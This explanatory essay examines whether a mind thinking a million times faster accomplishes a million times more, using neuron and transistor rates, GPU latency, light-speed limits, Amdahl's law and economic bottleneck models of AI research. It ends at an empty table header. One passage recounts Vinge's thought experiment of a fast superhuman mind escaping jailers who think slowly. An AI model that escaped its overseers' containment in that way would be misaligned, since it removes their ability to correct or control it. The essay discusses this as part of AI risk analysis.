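# Does a mind that thinks a million times faster accomplish a million times more?

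## What does it mean for a mind to run a million times faster?

Accelerated thinking is the idea that an artificial mind could do the same thinking as a human in far less time. Such a mind is usually an AI system or a brain emulation, which is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. Writers have named speeds of a thousand, a million and even a trillion times the human rate, and they often use the same number for how much more such a mind could do. Whether that is justified depends first on what the number measures.

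It relates two clocks. Wall-clock time is ordinary time, as an outside observer measures it. Subjective time counts how much thinking a mind gets done, in units of what a human thinks in a second, a day or a year. (The word carries no claim about what the mind feels, or whether it feels anything.) The speedup factor, written s, is the ratio of the two:

s = subjective time ÷ wall-clock time

A mind with s = 1,000,000 does a million seconds of human thinking, or about eleven and a half days, in one second of real time. Multiplying or dividing by s gives the other conversions.

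| Speedup factor (s) | Wall-clock time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one wall-clock second | Subjective time in one wall-clock day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 2.8 hours | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 12 days | 2,700 years |
| 1,000,000,000 | 32 milliseconds | 32 years | 2.7 million years |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 32 microseconds | 32,000 years | 2.7 billion years |

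The last row deserves a second look. A single day at a trillion-fold would hold more than half the age of the Earth.

The best-known description of a mind like this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan, in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes at length. Bostrom's term is "speed superintelligence": a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a brain emulation on fast hardware. At ten thousand-fold it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million-fold it could get through a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures agree with the table. A thousand subjective years at 32 seconds each take just under nine hours, and a four-hour afternoon at ten thousand-fold holds four and a half years, which is about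 right for a doctorate. Bostrom also imagines a friend dropping a teacup, which the fast mind watches as it sinks towards the carpet over several hours. (Here he was a little generous: a fall of one metre lasts 0.45 seconds, or 75 minutes at ten thousand-fold.)

### Speed, copies and quality

Bostrom distinguishes speed superintelligence from two other kinds, one that comes from joining many minds and one that comes from thinking better. People easily confuse the three because each can look like "more thinking per year".

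A thousand copies of a mind, each running at human speed, do as much thinking in a year as one mind running a thousand times faster, but s for each copy is still 1. The difference matters when a task has serial steps, which must be done one after another because each depends on the last, rather than parallel steps, which different workers can do at the same time. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg 2018) gives two examples from computing. One processor needs a number of steps proportional to N to add up N numbers, but N processors can add them in pairs, then add the pair sums, and so on, finishing in about log N steps (about 20 for a million numbers). Calculating how three bodies move under one another's gravity can't be split up this way, because the positions at each moment depend on the positions just before. A faster processor speeds up both calculations, while extra processors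 help only with the addition.

Speed of thought is also different from quality of thought, a distinction that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made early. In an argument about whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, asked the reader to imagine being a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. He thought the prisoner would surely find a way out over years of subjective time. He called this kind of fast mind "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind. He illustrated the difference with a dog that thinks enormously fast, which presumably would not arrive at a single human idea even after ten centuries of canine life. Extra subjective time lets a mind do more of what it can already do, but a larger s may not help with what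 it cannot do at all.

### Where the million comes from

The figure comes from comparing how often neurons fire with how often transistors switch. A transistor can switch billions of times a second. A neuron fires far less often, though how much less depends on the neuron. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a hundred times a second for the fastest neurons. Others put the fastest at about a thousand and the median neuron nearer one. A chip that ticks a billion times a second is ten million, one million or one billion times faster than neurons firing at those three rates, so a million is the cautious end of the range.

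The quickest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, while signals in wires and optical fibres travel at a good part of the speed of light. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter on the forms of superintelligence in Bostrom's book, digital minds would have components ten million times faster than neurons, and those components could communicate about two million times faster.

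Well before that, in a book chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) calculated that a mind running a million times faster would experience 19,500 subjective years in one week of physical time (the correct figure is about 19,200). In a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he again cited the gap between a processor's billion ticks a second and the brain's one to a hundred as a major reason computers could beat brains once they ran the right algorithms.

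The later version by Yudkowsky and Soares is more careful. They suppose that matching a single neural spike takes a thousand transistor operations in series. Dividing the transistors' ten-million-fold speed advantage by a thousand leaves ten thousand, so they argue that even hardware that existed in 2025 could in principle think ten thousand times faster than a person. They chose the thousand as a deliberately generous allowance, to set a lower bound on what physics permits, and not as a prediction of what simulating a neuron would take. They also leave out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it needed many more than a thousand steps in series.

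These statements all describe components. They put limits on how fast a mind could run on a machine built for the purpose, but they don't measure how fast any existing machine thinks.

### The linear claim

Suppose someone did build a mind with s equal to a million. How much would it accomplish? Write A(s, T) for what a mind with speedup factor s accomplishes in wall-clock time T. The linear claim is that

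A(s, T) = s × A(1, T)

or in words, that a mind sped up s times accomplishes s times as much in the same wall-clock time. The definition of s guarantees much less than this. It guarantees only that the mind does s × T worth of thinking. Getting from there to the linear claim takes two more assumptions. One is that A(s, T) = A(1, sT): a mind that fits a million years of thinking into one year accomplishes what an ordinary mind would in a million ordinary years. For that to hold, everything else the work depends on has to keep pace with the thinking. The other is that A(1, sT) = s × A(1, T), so that a million years of work yield a million times what one year yields. Either assumption can fail without the other. How A actually changes as s rises, with everything else fixed, is what "returns to thinking speed" will mean from here on.

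Few people state the linear claim this baldly, but many rely on it. In *Slow Motion Videos as AI Risk Intuition Pumps*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch makes vivid use of it to argue that AI could endanger humanity. He recommends showing people a film of a station platform shot with a high-speed camera, in which the waiting passengers hardly seem to move. He then asks them to picture AI systems around the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people do, for ten million subjective years in one calendar year. When he wrote the piece, he had tried the argument on about thirty people, half of them with the video, and he found that those who watched it spent longer coming up with their own ideas of what might go wrong.

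The thought experiment conveys a difference in speed vividly, but it takes ten million, a ratio of transistor rates to neuron rates, and ends by applying it to "actions" in the world. One of Critch's readers asked whether actions would speed up too, since machinery has its own characteristic pace. Another, following an argument by Nikita Sokolsky, doubted that a ten-million-fold difference in processing speed would produce a ten-million-fold difference in capability. This reader pointed out that the energy needed to speed up a movement rises with the square of the velocity, so a drone flying a hundred times faster would need at least ten thousand times the energy. A third calculated from the frame rates that the film slows the platform by a factor of about 26, and would have to slow it about 400,000 times more to match the speedup it illustrates. Critch granted that speed is neither necessary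 nor sufficient, but defended the argument as a way to get people thinking.

A bolder version comes from a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate has taken place. The commenter wrote that a thousand-fold speedup would "deliver research from the year 3000 within a year", but only for theoretical work and work that needs little computing for simulations. Someone replied that one mind running a thousand times faster might match a thousand researchers, which is far less than a millennium of science, and that experiments would slow it down anyway. The commenter then explained that the claim assumed a whole population of fast minds. Bostrom similarly describes a working day that contains a millennium of *intellectual* work. These writers restrict the linear claim to tasks that consist of thinking, but other people tend to leave out the restriction when they repeat the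 number.

### Clock rates and thinking speeds

For a brain emulation, s has a clear meaning because one can compare the simulated brain with the original step by step. An AI model has no original, and there is a serious objection to applying the transistor argument to it.

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Ege Erdil (2024) estimated how fast a large language model runs on a graphics processor, or GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models. A GPU's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but nothing useful happens in one tick. On Nvidia's A100, whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second, reading from the nearest cache memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. With other overheads, the chip needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of a language model's work.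 A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model of the time might have had a hundred layers with at least two multiplications in each, and each multiplication must wait for the one before. Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds and produce a single token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The model needs that token before it can start on the next, so it produces about 50 a second.

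The chip can serve many users during the same 20 milliseconds, so its total output may be enormous, but this is the parallel kind of gain. Twenty thousand conversations at 50 tokens a second add up to a million tokens a second, while each train of thought still runs at 50 tokens a second.

In the 20 milliseconds the model takes to produce one token, the A100's clock ticks about 28 million times, while a neuron firing a hundred times a second fires twice (this arithmetic is not Erdil's). If a token is anything like a small step of thought, the transistor's ten-million-fold speed advantage nearly disappears at the level of the model.

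Erdil preferred to compare raw computation. By the estimate he used, the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, while a language model of early 2024 needed between 10^11 and 10^12 for each token. A brain's worth of computing could therefore run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, and he concluded that the models of that time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. This conclusion is weaker than the calculation because, as one person replied, the brain figure describes what goes on inside the brain, and a process that uses less computation might produce the same results. The same person noted that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, easily a hundred times what a programmer writes. Erdil answered that quality has to count, since a computer can generate random tokens very quickly. He added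 that GPT-4 took longer over each token than its predecessor GPT-3.5, yet anyone with a hard problem would call GPT-4 the faster thinker. He accepted that AIs can think faster than humans but denied that they do so by seven orders of magnitude.

Both sides seem to be partly right, and s has no single value for an AI model. It makes sense relative to a class of tasks that the model and a person can both do to the same standard. A model can be a thousand times faster than a person at one class of tasks, slower at another, and unable to do a third.

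#### Tokens against words

A rough comparison of output rates shows how far language models are from a million times human speed. People speak at about two and a half words a second, read at about four, and type at about one if they are quick. A token averages about three-quarters of a word. Erdil's 50 tokens a second, which he called not too far from reading speed, is therefore about 37 words a second, or roughly nine times reading speed and fifteen times speaking speed.

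Faster machines already existed by 2025. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, the essayist Gwern discusses a demonstration in which hardware from the chip maker Cerebras ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second. That is roughly 1,100 words a second, or 280 times reading speed, 450 times speaking speed, and more than a thousand times the speed of a fast typist. This 2025 figure is for a mid-sized model and doesn't show how fast the largest models of late 2026 can run. To talk a million times faster than a person, a model would need to produce about 3.3 million tokens a second, some 2,200 times the rate in the demonstration.

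The LessWrong commenter with the year 3000 in mind made a similar calculation. A person works intensively for perhaps 30 of the week's 168 hours, so a machine that never rests gains a factor of 5.6 even at human thinking speed. Reaching a thousand-fold speedup takes another factor of about 180, which the commenter equated with 240 tokens a second. This implies that human thought runs at one word a second. On that reckoning, the Cerebras machine was already six thousand times faster than a person, but it did not produce the research expected by the year 8000. The commenter was assuming a model as capable as a human researcher, which this one was not, so token rate alone does not give s.

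Erdil's 20 milliseconds applies to one way of running one kind of model on general-purpose chips. Gwern's essay, though not a direct reply to Erdil, lists ways to cut that delay. Engineers could remove the redundancy from a model's written-out reasoning, or train the model to do that reasoning internally in a few passes. They could prune the model and merge its layers, give it a vocabulary so large that a handful of tokens spell out a program, and etch the finished model permanently into a chip that runs hotter and faster than any general processor. They could also run several short attempts in parallel and keep the best one. With all of these combined, Gwern would not be surprised if a programming task that took the fast system 1,500 milliseconds could be done in about 10.

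That would be a further 150-fold speedup. If a human programmer needed an hour to write the same program (an assumed figure), 1.5 seconds would be a speedup of 2,400 and 10 milliseconds a speedup of 360,000. So a speedup not far short of a million is conceivable for small, self-contained pieces of writing, though it would depend on many improvements that nobody has yet combined. Part of the gain would also come from using fewer steps rather than taking the same steps faster. Gwern doubts there would ever be much demand for complicated programs in milliseconds, and offers the exercise mainly to discourage people from picturing a future AI at the pace of today's chatbots.

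### How small a fast mind has to be

The speed of light gives a simple test of whether a mind a million or a trillion times faster than a human's could exist at all.

A signal moving at 100 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres long in about 1.5 milliseconds. If a mind running a million times faster must keep the same crossing time relative to its speed of thought, a signal has to cross it in about 1.5 nanoseconds. Light travels about 45 centimetres in that time, so the mind can be no more than about 45 centimetres across.

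| Speedup factor (s) | Time for a signal to cross the mind | Largest size, with signals at light speed | Subjective wait for a New York–London round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 microseconds | 450 metres | 37 seconds |
| 1,000,000 | 1.5 nanoseconds | 45 centimetres | 10 hours |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.5 picoseconds | 0.45 millimetres | 1.2 years |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1.5 femtoseconds | 0.45 micrometres | 1,200 years |

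A million-fold mind could therefore be up to three times as long as a brain, which is tight but leaves room. A trillion-fold mind would have to be smaller than a bacterium. A ball of diamond that size, 0.45 micrometres across, contains about eight billion atoms, fewer than the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Sandberg suggests that the likely limit on storage is about one bit per atom, which would give this mind roughly a gigabyte.

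Switching speed leads to the same conclusion. According to Sandberg, above about 10^15 transitions a second, the energy involved exceeds the strength of chemical bonds and ordinary matter starts to break apart. A neuron fires a hundred times a second. If each firing requires a thousand serial operations, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use, a millionfold speedup requires 10^11 operations a second. Semiconductor devices can switch in about a picosecond, which is fast enough. A trillionfold speedup would require 10^17 operations a second, a hundred times Sandberg's limit.

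Power is another obstacle. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If each step of thought used as much energy as it does in a brain, a million-fold mind would draw 20 megawatts, enough to supply a small town. Packed into a ball 45 centimetres across, it would give off roughly 400 watts per cubic centimetre. A participant in the discussion of Erdil's post put the heat output of a modern processor at about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre of chip. By that estimate, chips already exceed this density, but only in a layer a millimetre thick with a cooler on top. A trillion-fold mind would draw 20 terawatts, close to humanity's entire energy consumption.

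The size limit came up when Erdil argued about real hardware with an engineer who works on chips for running AI models. The engineer said that giving every connection in a model its own arithmetic unit would let a model the size of GPT-3.5 run one to two million times faster than the brain, using about 310,000 times the silicon of a single top-end GPU. Erdil countered with a larger machine of 10^15 units. Its silicon would cover about two square kilometres, and light takes so long to cross a kilometre that the whole machine could not run in sync at more than about 300,000 cycles a second. The engineer had assumed a thousand cycles a second for the brain, so the speedup would be 300. The engineer replied that modern chips do not run in sync, and that the work could flow through thousands of separate chips as on an assembly line. An assembly line does increase the number of thoughts finished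 per second, but, as Erdil pointed out, each thought still has to travel the length of it. Denser, three-dimensional chips would relieve the problem if they could be cooled.

A mind need not keep the brain's crossing time. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, an essay on computers the size of planets, notes that large systems remain possible but have long delays between their parts, since light allows only about 25 exchanges a second across a body the size of the Earth. A mind could have a small, fast core that consults a larger, slower store, or it could train its most urgent skills into a few quick circuits, as a reader of Critch's post proposed. We would then have to say which part of the mind s refers to. The figure of a trillion could perhaps describe some tiny component, but the arithmetic rules it out as the speed of a whole mind comparable to a human one.

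A mind could still run a million times faster, but distant places would seem more remote to it, and it would have to keep anything it needed often close by. New York and London are about 5,600 kilometres apart, and light takes 37 milliseconds to make the round trip. The mind would wait ten subjective hours for a reply, or nearly fifteen over optical fibre, where light travels at about 70 per cent of its full speed. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* puts the round-trip delay at three subjective days. That is a quarter of a second of real time, about what a message to the far side of the world takes in practice.

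## What is the most that faster thinking can add when other work stays slow?

A million-fold mind waits very little wall-clock time for a reply from London, but most projects include much longer waits, such as for cells to divide, a supplier to deliver, or a committee to hold its monthly meeting. If thinking speeds up and these steps do not, they limit how much sooner the project can finish, and the limit is easy to calculate.

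### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a person one year. A share p of the year is thinking, the remaining 1 − p is everything else, and the two never overlap. A mind with speedup factor s does the thinking in p/s of a year, while everything else still takes 1 − p. The project now lasts (1 − p) + p/s years instead of one, so

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the overall speedup can never exceed 1/(1 − p). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors would do little to speed up the parts of a program that have to run in sequence.

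| Share of the project that is thinking (p) | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 | s = 1,000,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.998 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| 0.9 | 9.91 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.99 | 90.99 | 99.99 | 100.00 |

The last two columns are almost equal. A trillion-fold mind thinks a million times faster than a million-fold mind, but in the most favourable row this raises the overall speedup only from 99.99 to 100. Even a thousand-fold mind gets more than nine-tenths of the available gain in every row. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99, however, makes the project about ten times faster at any of these speeds.

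The linear claim is even roughly true only if p is extremely close to 1. A project gets half the benefit of a speedup when everything else takes as long as the accelerated thinking. At a million-fold speedup, a year of thinking takes 32 seconds, so a year-long project gets at least half the benefit only if no more than about 32 seconds of it is other work. One five-minute phone call to a person at ordinary speed reduces the overall speedup to about 95,000-fold, and one eight-hour day of laboratory work reduces it to about 1,100-fold. At a trillion-fold, the limit on other work for the whole year is 32 microseconds.

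### The programmer who waits a year

People tend to overestimate p for their own work because they do other things during the waits. The waits are hard to ignore in a thought experiment posted on LessWrong, in which the reader imagines waking up as an artificial mind with s equal to a million, in a dark room with a computer terminal. (The room is dark because no graphics chip can draw 60 million frames a second.) To this mind, a one-gigahertz workstation seems to run at one kilohertz. Before the mind can test a program, the computer has to compile it, which means translating the code into instructions the machine can execute. Compiling even a simple program takes about thirty seconds, which feels like about a year to the mind.

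In the thought experiment, such a mind would do better to write books than to do engineering. At one book per subjective year, it would finish one every thirty seconds of real time. A fast internet connection would feel like an early-1990s modem, but it could still bring in enough text to learn from.

In the discussion that followed, one participant said that a single week-long simulation takes up 1 per cent of a two-year project. Another admitted to spending about 10 per cent of working time waiting for simulations, and to having given this little weight because the waits doubled as short holidays. Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to 100-fold in the first case and 10-fold in the second. The second participant then suggested splitting a computer game into a hundred pieces, writing all of them, and compiling them in one batch, which might multiply the 10-fold gain by another hundred.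 Someone replied that a subjective year would pass before the first piece came back from the compiler, and the mind would have to relearn what it had written. The participant thought this tolerable, since a mind with so much time could write immaculate notes.

Batching helps because it spreads one compile over many pieces of work, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one piece. A piece that needs twenty corrections, each depending on the last, still needs twenty compiles, which take ten minutes of wall-clock time, or nearly twenty subjective years.

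### A year of work every day

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers a more extreme kind of isolation, using the time chamber from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. The chamber is a room whose door opens once a day. A full year passes inside between openings, so s is 365. Nothing, not even a message, enters or leaves during that year, and the occupants age by a year.

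Gwern finds surprisingly few good uses for a chamber in which a year passes for each day outside. A hedge fund could send in its analysts with a large store of data and get a year's research a day later, ahead of its competitors. Google could send in its Android programmers to work through a year's worth of bugs. In such cases, a head start might be worth the millions of dollars needed to persuade people to go in. The chamber could also age cheese, or show in about 27 years whether a disk designed to last 10,000 years really does. For computing, it would be useful only for long serial calculations, since 365 cheap servers can do a year of parallel calculation in a day without it.

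Other work is poorly suited to the chamber. People inside cannot run a drug trial on patients who are outside. Even a statistical summary of published studies is difficult, because papers often omit a number that the researcher needs and can get only by writing to the authors. A group cut off for a year may also spend most of it on a mistake that an outsider would have noticed at once. When the Android programmers leave the chamber, someone still has to review their patches, test them in real conditions and deliver them to customers. Gwern explains this last problem with Amdahl's law. If nine-tenths of a project can be done in the chamber, running time 365 times faster there makes the whole project 9.8 times faster, and no chamber, however fast, could make it more than 10 times faster.

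Gwern nevertheless thinks a brain emulation would escape most of the chamber's limits, and suspects that people who dismiss fast minds are picturing someone locked inside it. An emulation keeps its internet connection. At a 365-fold speedup, a web page that loads in a second would seem to take six minutes, which is tedious but much better than waiting up to a year in the chamber. Meanwhile, the emulation can switch to another project or slow itself down. It can also use the outside world's power stations and chip factories. Because it doesn't age, it could earn a dozen PhDs without losing the best decades of its life, as a human would.

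These are good reasons to expect more from an emulation than from the chamber, but most of them concern the drawbacks of isolation, and none of them shortens a drug trial. A fast mind can finish more projects in a year by switching between them while it waits, but each project still takes at least as long as its slow steps.

### When money can move to the slow work

Amdahl's law treats the slow work as fixed, but when one part of a laboratory's work becomes cheap, the laboratory can spend the savings on another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), presents a model of research that allows for this. Jones wanted a quantitative answer to a question raised by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic: which other factors become limiting once intelligence is plentiful?

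Jones divides research into many tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. "Machines" covers everything that isn't labour, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The rate of progress depends on a kind of average of the work done on all the tasks:

rate of progress ∝ (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where r is the amount of work done on a task. The bottleneck parameter θ (theta) determines how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. With θ = 1 this is the ordinary average. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which small values dominate. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the least-served task counts. Suppose there are two equally important tasks, both with r equal to 1, and the work done on one of them rises without limit. The ordinary average also rises without limit, but the harmonic mean never gets beyond 2.

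A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money among the tasks so as to make progress as fast as possible. Let k be the share of spending that goes to machines, and let s be the factor by which machines become more productive (Jones writes λ for this). Progress then speeds up at first by

((1 − k) + k/s^b)^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

When θ = −1, b is one half and the formula becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − k) + k/√s)². This looks like Amdahl's law, but with k in place of p, √s in place of s, and the whole denominator squared.

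In American and OECD figures, labour is about two-thirds of research spending, so Jones takes k to be one-third. Unlimited machine productivity then makes progress 2.25 times faster, and a thousandfold rise already makes it 2.18 times faster. The limit is very sensitive to θ. It is 3.4 times at θ = −0.5 and 1.8 times at θ = −2.

Amdahl's law with p equal to one-third gives a limit of only 1.5. The difference comes from moving money between tasks. If the machine tasks cost nothing and the laboratory left its budget alone, the tasks done by people would go on at the same pace and progress would be 1.5 times faster, as Amdahl's law predicts. But the laboratory could also move the third of its budget that used to pay for machines to the remaining tasks. Their funding would rise from two-thirds of the budget to all of it, which is another factor of 1.5, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. This works only if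 more money makes the slow tasks go faster. A laboratory can hire more technicians to prepare more samples, but it can't shorten a ten-year follow-up study by spending more, so 1.5 is the better estimate for a project held up by such a study.

#### Speed that costs more

The s in Jones's formula is a speedup in output per dollar. He assumes that a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine does more of it per dollar than a person would, and the productivity of machines appears in his equation for the rate of progress only in combination with their price. If a mind thinks a thousand times faster but costs a thousand times as much per hour to run, each thought costs the same as before, so s is 1 and progress per dollar doesn't change.

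This could easily happen, since a mind that uses as much energy as a brain for each step of thought needs power in proportion to its speed. Its owners could use the same electricity to run a million copies at ordinary speed instead of one mind a million times faster. The copies are just as good in the model, because it adds up the work that machines do on a task. It therefore leaves out any advantage in finishing a chain of serial thoughts sooner. Amdahl's law includes that advantage but not the cost, so a forecast about a fast mind needs both calculations.

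#### Taking over more of the work

Making machines better at what they already do is only one way to speed up research in this model. They can also take over tasks that people do now, and this raises the limit much further. If people keep a share h of the tasks they currently do, and machines become unlimitedly productive at the rest, the limit at θ = −1 is

1 ÷ (h × (1 − k))²

Suppose AI takes over 90 per cent of human research tasks, so that h is 0.1. With k still one-third, h × (1 − k) is one-fifteenth, and progress can be at most 225 times faster. If AI takes over only 25 per cent, the product is one-half and the limit is 4. Jones calculates that, however good the machines are, they must take over roughly half of human research tasks before progress can be ten times faster.

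The linear claim holds if no task stays slow. In Jones's example, machines do half of all tasks at the start, and automating the rest while raising productivity a million-fold would make research 2.25 million times faster. But the tasks include those done by laboratory equipment, so centrifuges and telescopes would have to improve a million-fold as well as thinking. Jones also considers a more modest case in which AI does only half of the machine tasks and people keep all of theirs. Unlimited intelligence then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.44.

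All these multiples describe the initial jump. If later discoveries are harder than earlier ones, as the evidence suggests for economic growth and computer chips, the longer-run acceleration will be smaller.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The result depends heavily on θ, and the main statistical support for a value near −1 is a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it negative in every one, with a median of about −1. Their estimates are based on how results varied with the people involved, not with the machines. The finding that weak colleagues hold back strong ones is some reason to expect slow experiments to hold back fast thinking, but it is indirect evidence for a value of θ that covers both thinking and experiments.

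Jones adds two rougher tests. One is whether failure in a single essential task ruins the whole project, as a faulty seal can ruin a rocket. If so, θ cannot be above zero. The other is whether progress exploded when some important task became vastly easier. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis by hand would take Jones a lifetime and takes his computer a minute, yet progress in economics has not sped up nearly as much. This suggests a low θ, but only for fields where most of the work was not calculation. Jones expects θ and the share of automatable tasks to differ between fields. He thinks very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously but have a modest effect on drug development or particle physics.

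### Computing power in AI research

These estimates are most debated for AI research. If AI systems do the research that improves AI, faster thinking could lead to still faster thinking, even with no new hardware. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a fixed supply may hold back even a very fast researcher.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. In terms of Jones's parameter θ, σ = 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5. A fixed supply of computing power puts a ceiling on progress if σ is below 1, but not if it is 1 or more.

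The table applies this to million-fold and trillion-fold increases in thinking, with computing power fixed. It weights the two inputs equally, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) does when calculating the ceilings.

| θ | σ | Acceleration from a million times more thinking | From a trillion times more | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
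| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 109 | 555 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | none |

Research in the last row has no ceiling, but a million times more thinking makes it only a thousand times faster, so the linear claim can fail even without a hard limit.

#### What the laboratories' spending shows

In earlier work, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson assumed that σ between computing power and scientists was 1, and checked the assumption with estimates from 10,000 random resamplings of their data. They noted that if scientists were harder to replace with computing power than this value implies, the best investment plan might put more money into scientists.

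In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ at four leading AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data ran from 2014 to 2024 and gave 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how much more computing power per employee a company used when computing power became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase means that computing power and researchers can replace each other.

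Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means the inputs are good substitutes and a fast thinker would meet no ceiling. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models, and those models keep growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could afford, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

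The same history supports both answers, depending on whether we use the price of raw computing or the price of a large experiment. Raw computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as we would expect if it could replace staff. But an experiment at the size of the largest models became more expensive relative to researchers. If that is the relevant price, the companies spent a growing share on something even as its price rose, which we would expect if they couldn't do without it.

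The data don't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024, with a third as much going to research computing as to training, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of experiments at the largest scale never changed, so they acknowledge that the estimate based on those experiments could be badly wrong. The estimate based on raw computing power is also uncertain. It fell to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated computing prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which implies that there is a ceiling, though a high one.

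#### Can small changes predict large ones?

A more basic objection to all such numbers is that they extrapolate far beyond the data. Forethought points out that economists usually estimate θ from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changes by a factor of about two. Applying the result to a thousand-fold or million-fold change assumes that the same curve continues. The estimates are also based on adding workers rather than giving the same workers more time to think. And estimates over longer periods tend to put θ closer to zero, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do in days.

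Forethought also doubts that experiments at the largest scale are essential. Over the preceding decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of computing power, so fewer of them could be run. Yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This counts against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. More efficient algorithms also let researchers run more small experiments on the same hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025) make a similar point in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* about the months it takes to train each new model, which they treat as a second obstacle alongside the fixed supply of computing power.

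Forethought's best guess for θ in AI research is between −0.2 and 0. It rests largely on conversations with AI researchers and on the judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is doubtful. But the height of the ceiling is the original question, so this guess is more an informed opinion about the answer than a measurement of θ. The objection about small changes also applies in both directions, because if nobody knows how the curve continues, the true ceiling could be lower or higher than the estimates suggest.

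Later work has not settled the matter. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list computing power for experiments as one of five possible bottlenecks in AI research, along with human labour, data, and the computing power to train and run models. They estimate that for progress to keep accelerating without more of these inputs, each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent, though they think it has been rising.

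*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the tasks within AI research much as Jones does, with σ at 0.61 in the main case and a range from 0 to 0.83. At 0.61, automating half of the tasks lets research go at most about 6 times faster than people could manage alone, and automating 90 per cent lets it go at most about 370 times faster, no matter how much work AI does on the automated tasks. In the model, doing those tasks faster only brings research closer to the ceiling, and raising the ceiling takes AI that can do more of the tasks still left to people. On Tadepalli's central estimates, each doubling of all the research effort spent so far cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling about eleven-fold. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so the real ceiling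 could be lower.

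## How much does longer thinking achieve when no new information is needed?

Some tasks involve no waiting. Someone proving a theorem or choosing a chess move may already have every relevant fact and only need to work out the answer. Amdahl's law sets no ceiling on the speedup of such a task, because p is 1. The linear claim then depends entirely on its second assumption, that a million years of work yield a million times as much as one year.

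### Larger problems

A mind that thinks s times faster can take s times as many steps in the same wall-clock time. How much larger a problem it can then solve depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the problem's size, N. If the number of steps grows as N³, the mind can solve a problem larger only by a factor of the cube root of s. If the number of steps doubles with each added element, it can handle only log₂ s more elements.

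| Steps needed | Example | s = 1,000 | s = 1,000,000 | s = 1,000,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
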